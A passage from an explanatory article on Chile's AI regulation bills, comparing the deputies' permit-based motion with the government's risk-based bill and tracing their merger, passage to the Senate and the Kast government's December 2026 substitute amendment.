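| Before use | A permit for every system | No general permit; mandatory rules for high-risk systems |
| Serious incidents | Companies and users must report them, and the system is suspended | Anyone may report them, and the operator must respond |
| Supervising body | A National AI Commission with no members | The data protection agency |
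| Penalties | 200 or 400 UTM, and prison for banned systems | Fines, up to 20,000 UTM in the version before the Senate in 2026 |
| Test environments | None | Yes |
| Help for small firms | None | Priority in test environments, training and adjusted standards |

Under the government's definition, an AI system produces content, predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its physical or digital surroundings. A spreadsheet's trend line might still count, since it is a prediction. This matters much less than it did under the motion, because the government's bill would not require a permit for a spreadsheet.

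The government left the list of high-risk uses to a regulation so that officials could update it without a new law. This partly addresses Barros's warning that laws on technology quickly become outdated. But Congress would have to pass the law without knowing exactly which systems the strictest rules would cover.

Companies could sell or use a high-risk system once it met rules on risk management, data, technical documentation, logs, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy and security. They would have to assess compliance themselves, monitor systems after sale, and switch off, withdraw or recall any that did not comply. This removes most of the workload that Acuña feared, but the authorities would often learn of a bad system only after people had started using it.

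The motion was stricter on police surveillance. The government's bill banned only live biometric identification in public places, while the motion also covered recordings. The government would have let public security bodies use the technology against any offence more serious than a minor infraction, and its message does not mention the court order that the motion required. But the government added bans on building face databases from images scraped off the internet and on reading people's emotions at work, at school, at borders and in criminal justice.

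The government could also fill the gap left by the Commission missing from the motion. Reasoning that every AI system depends on data, it gave enforcement to the data protection agency, which Congress was then creating through a separate bill. An unpaid council of officials, academics, companies and civil society groups would advise the science minister. This council resembles the unpaid commission in the sponsors' discarded draft, except that the council would not rule on applications.

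According to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* (2026), the merged bill sets a maximum fine of 20,000 UTM, or about 1.46 billion pesos (US$1.4 million) in December 2026. This is fifty times the motion's highest fine, so a large company would have more reason to take it seriously.

In the test environments, a company could try out a system for a limited time before launch, under a plan agreed with a public body. If it kept to the plan, it could avoid administrative penalties, but it would still have to compensate anyone it harmed. The motion, by contrast, would have required start-ups and multinationals to go through the same permit process.

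### The CV software under the government's bill

Under the government's bill, the supermarket in Santiago that wanted to rank job applicants could have started as soon as its software met the rules, instead of waiting up to 120 days for a permit as under the motion. This assumes the regulation would have listed hiring as high risk, which is likely, since CNN Chile names employment among the areas with stricter duties.

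The foreign firm that built the software would also have had duties under the 2024 text, which applied to systems whose output people use in Chile. The merged bill may be narrower, since according to CNN Chile it covers foreign companies domiciled in the country.

The rules on data would have covered the past hiring decisions used to train the model, which the motion's wording did not. If the supermarket then found that the software ranked women lower than equally qualified men, and this fault broke the rules, it would have had to stop using the software. But its report would not have automatically suspended the software for every other employer.

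### Where the shared ideas came from

Both bills ban harmful subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring and some biometric identification in public places. For high-risk systems, both require risk management, logs, human oversight and cybersecurity. Both also include measures to let people know when they are dealing with AI.

All of these ideas are in the European Commission's 2021 proposal, which the deputies used as their model, so the overlap is poor evidence that the government borrowed from their motion. The differences suggest that the government drew directly on European texts. Its bill omits the universal permit, the deputies' main addition to the European model. Its bans on face scraping and emotion recognition match ones that the European Parliament added to its version of the AI Act in June 2023, after the deputies had filed their motion.

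The hearings on the motion may have influenced the government's bill more than the motion itself did. Witnesses had criticized the permit, and the government cited the committee's work. But the government did not explain which advice it had followed, and following the European model would have led it away from a universal permit anyway.

### How Congress merged the bills

The Chamber merged the bills on an uncertain date between 7 May and 1 August 2024, when Pulso Legislativo FADMED listed them together. Under the organic law, the full Chamber had to decide on the merger after a committee proposed it. On 21 June, the Supreme Court's *Informe de proyecto de ley que “Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial”* (2024) referred only to the government's bill. But the judges were answering a letter that the Chamber had sent on 8 May, so the bills may already have been merged by 21 June.

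The government's text became the base of the merged bill, which kept its four risk classes. *Ley de inteligencia artificial*, a December 2025 analysis from the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025), traces the merged bill to the President's message of May 2024 and treats the government's articles as the original text. No article of the motion is known to have survived as a separate provision.

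After the merger, the sponsors could no longer get a separate vote on their text. But AI legislation now had the support of the government, which could propose the public bodies and spending that the sponsors could not. The sponsors also kept some influence. In August 2024, Aedo still chaired the Future committee, and Lagomarsino, Olivera and Oyarzo were still members. They could propose amendments to the merged bill, except on subjects reserved for the President.

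The committee did not work quickly despite the government's support. On 10 July the Chamber received the President's renewed request for "simple urgency", which asks Congress to speed up a bill. Three weeks later, according to Pulso Legislativo FADMED, the bill was not on the agenda for the committee's next meetings. The same summary reproduces the sponsors' discarded draft under both bill numbers, so readers could think the merged bill still required universal permits.

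Sources also give different titles for the merged bill. CNN Chile uses the motion's long title, which mentions robotics and related technologies. The Ministerio de Ciencia's *Traspaso de Gobierno 2022-2026*, a report for the incoming government, uses the shorter title of the government's bill, as do Amunátegui and colleagues. The long title probably persists because the motion has the older number. Its use does not mean that the Senate went back to the motion's text.

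### From the Chamber to the Senate

The Future committee heard more than 35 participants in 2023 and 2024, according to Amunátegui and colleagues. Etcheverry puts the number at about 100 experts, possibly because some organisations sent several people. The government amended the bill five times as it went through the Chamber.

The committee had approved the merged bill by June 2025. The government filed more amendments in August, and the full Chamber approved the bill and sent it to the Senate later that year. *Chile's Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill Advances to the Senate*, a news item from the digital policy project CADE, reports that the August amendments tied the bill to Chile's plan for data centres. Aldo Valle, then science minister, promised that the law would protect rights, enable innovation and build public trust.

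Amunátegui and colleagues counted 32 permanent articles in the original bill and 18 in the version that reached the Senate. The government had counted 31 in the original. According to CADE Project, the advisory council and a dedicated enforcement authority did not get through the Chamber.

CNN Chile nevertheless reported in November 2026 that the bill would create institutions to supervise companies, impose fines and audit high-risk systems. CADE Project's account seems more reliable on this point, because Amunátegui and colleagues list penalties, but no supervisory body, among the subjects of the Senate version. If so, the merged bill reached the Senate with a weakness like the motion's. It set rules and fines but didn't make clear who would enforce them.

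The deputies also added a duty to label audio, images, video and text that AI had generated or altered. This is the closest the merged bill came to one of the motion's own articles. But the deputies probably did not draw on the sponsors' wording, since the motion's rule did not cover text and the final European Act has a similar duty.

### The Kast government's change of course

José Antonio Kast succeeded Boric as President in March 2026. By late August his science minister, Ximena Lincolao, was preparing a substitute amendment to replace the whole text. According to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026), she called Boric's bill incongruous and objected that it followed a European law based on preventing risks and banning uses. She looked instead to the United States and Singapore, which she saw as encouraging investment and innovation.

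Lincolao wanted to drop the risk categories. In Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026), she argued that Chile should enable people to develop, test and experiment with AI at every level, and that a country that only watches is a passenger. She also called the choice between innovation and safety false.

That last argument does little to support her amendment, because Valle had also promised both innovation and protection, and he had kept the risk categories. Lincolao needed to show that the categories themselves would hold Chile back.

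Amunátegui and colleagues had already argued in more detail that lawmakers cannot sort general-purpose models by function, because the same model can do many different jobs. They also thought Chile, with a small industry and fewer resources than Europe, needed simpler rules. They proposed leaving out the risk categories, regulating AI sector by sector, and setting general technical standards for how developers build models.

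Their objection is strongest for companies that build general-purpose models, which cannot foresee every use. It is weaker when applied to a company using such a model. An employer that ranks CVs with a chatbot is using it for hiring, even if the chatbot can do other things.

Critics of Lincolao's plan worried about the people AI systems affect. In September, Corvalán (2026) reported in *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* that experts had warned that the government had to cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected. In the opinion column *Ley de IA en Chile*, Gandolfi (2026) saw a risk in regulating too late. He wanted Congress to look for a model that would protect people and build Chile's own AI capacity, instead of treating the debate as a contest between accelerating and restricting the technology.

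### The Senate committee's vote and the amendment

The Senate's committee on future challenges waited for the amendment, but the government did not file it in time. In early November 2026 the committee unanimously approved the merged bill in general without it, and the bill was ready for the full Senate. The committee provisionally set 4 December as the deadline for amendments.

In July 2026, the Chamber approved in general a separate bill on deepfakes, which are realistic imitations of people made with AI. Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026) reports 128 votes in favour of the deepfake bill, which recognises a right to "digital integrity". This bill appears to be boletín 17795-19, which Amunátegui and colleagues list as a separate proposal.

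Disagreement within the government caused part of the delay to the amendment. Lincolao's draft met technical, legal and financial objections from the ministry that manages the President's legislation, Kast's advisers and the finance ministry, according to Cooperativa's *“Pasada de máquina” de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026). One dispute concerned 100% accelerated depreciation, which would let technology firms deduct the full cost of an investment from their taxable income at once. T13's *Diferencias de Lincolao con Hacienda por la ley de IA* (2026) reported that the finance ministry rejected the proposal.

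The government filed the amendment on Friday 4 December. *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* (Olmos and Rivera, 2026) described it as a framework law that would allow people to develop, use and adopt AI without prior authorisation. The amendment focuses heavily on the state and leaves penalties to general and sector-specific laws. Lincolao said it enshrined the freedom to innovate.

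The lack of prior authorisation departs clearly from the motion, but less so from Boric's bill, which had no general permit either. The change to penalties matters more. Existing laws might punish an employer whose software discriminates against women, but a rejected applicant would first have to find out that software had made the decision. Hermosilla raised a similar problem in 2023 in evidence on opaque public systems.

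The government left tax incentives and the use of protected works for later debate. Senators cannot add the tax incentives because only the President may propose tax laws, so Lincolao would still have to persuade her own government to propose them.

The full Senate is not known to have voted on the bill by 7 December 2026. If the Senate adopts the amendment, the bill will return to the Chamber, which will then decide whether to accept a text very different from the one it approved in 2025.
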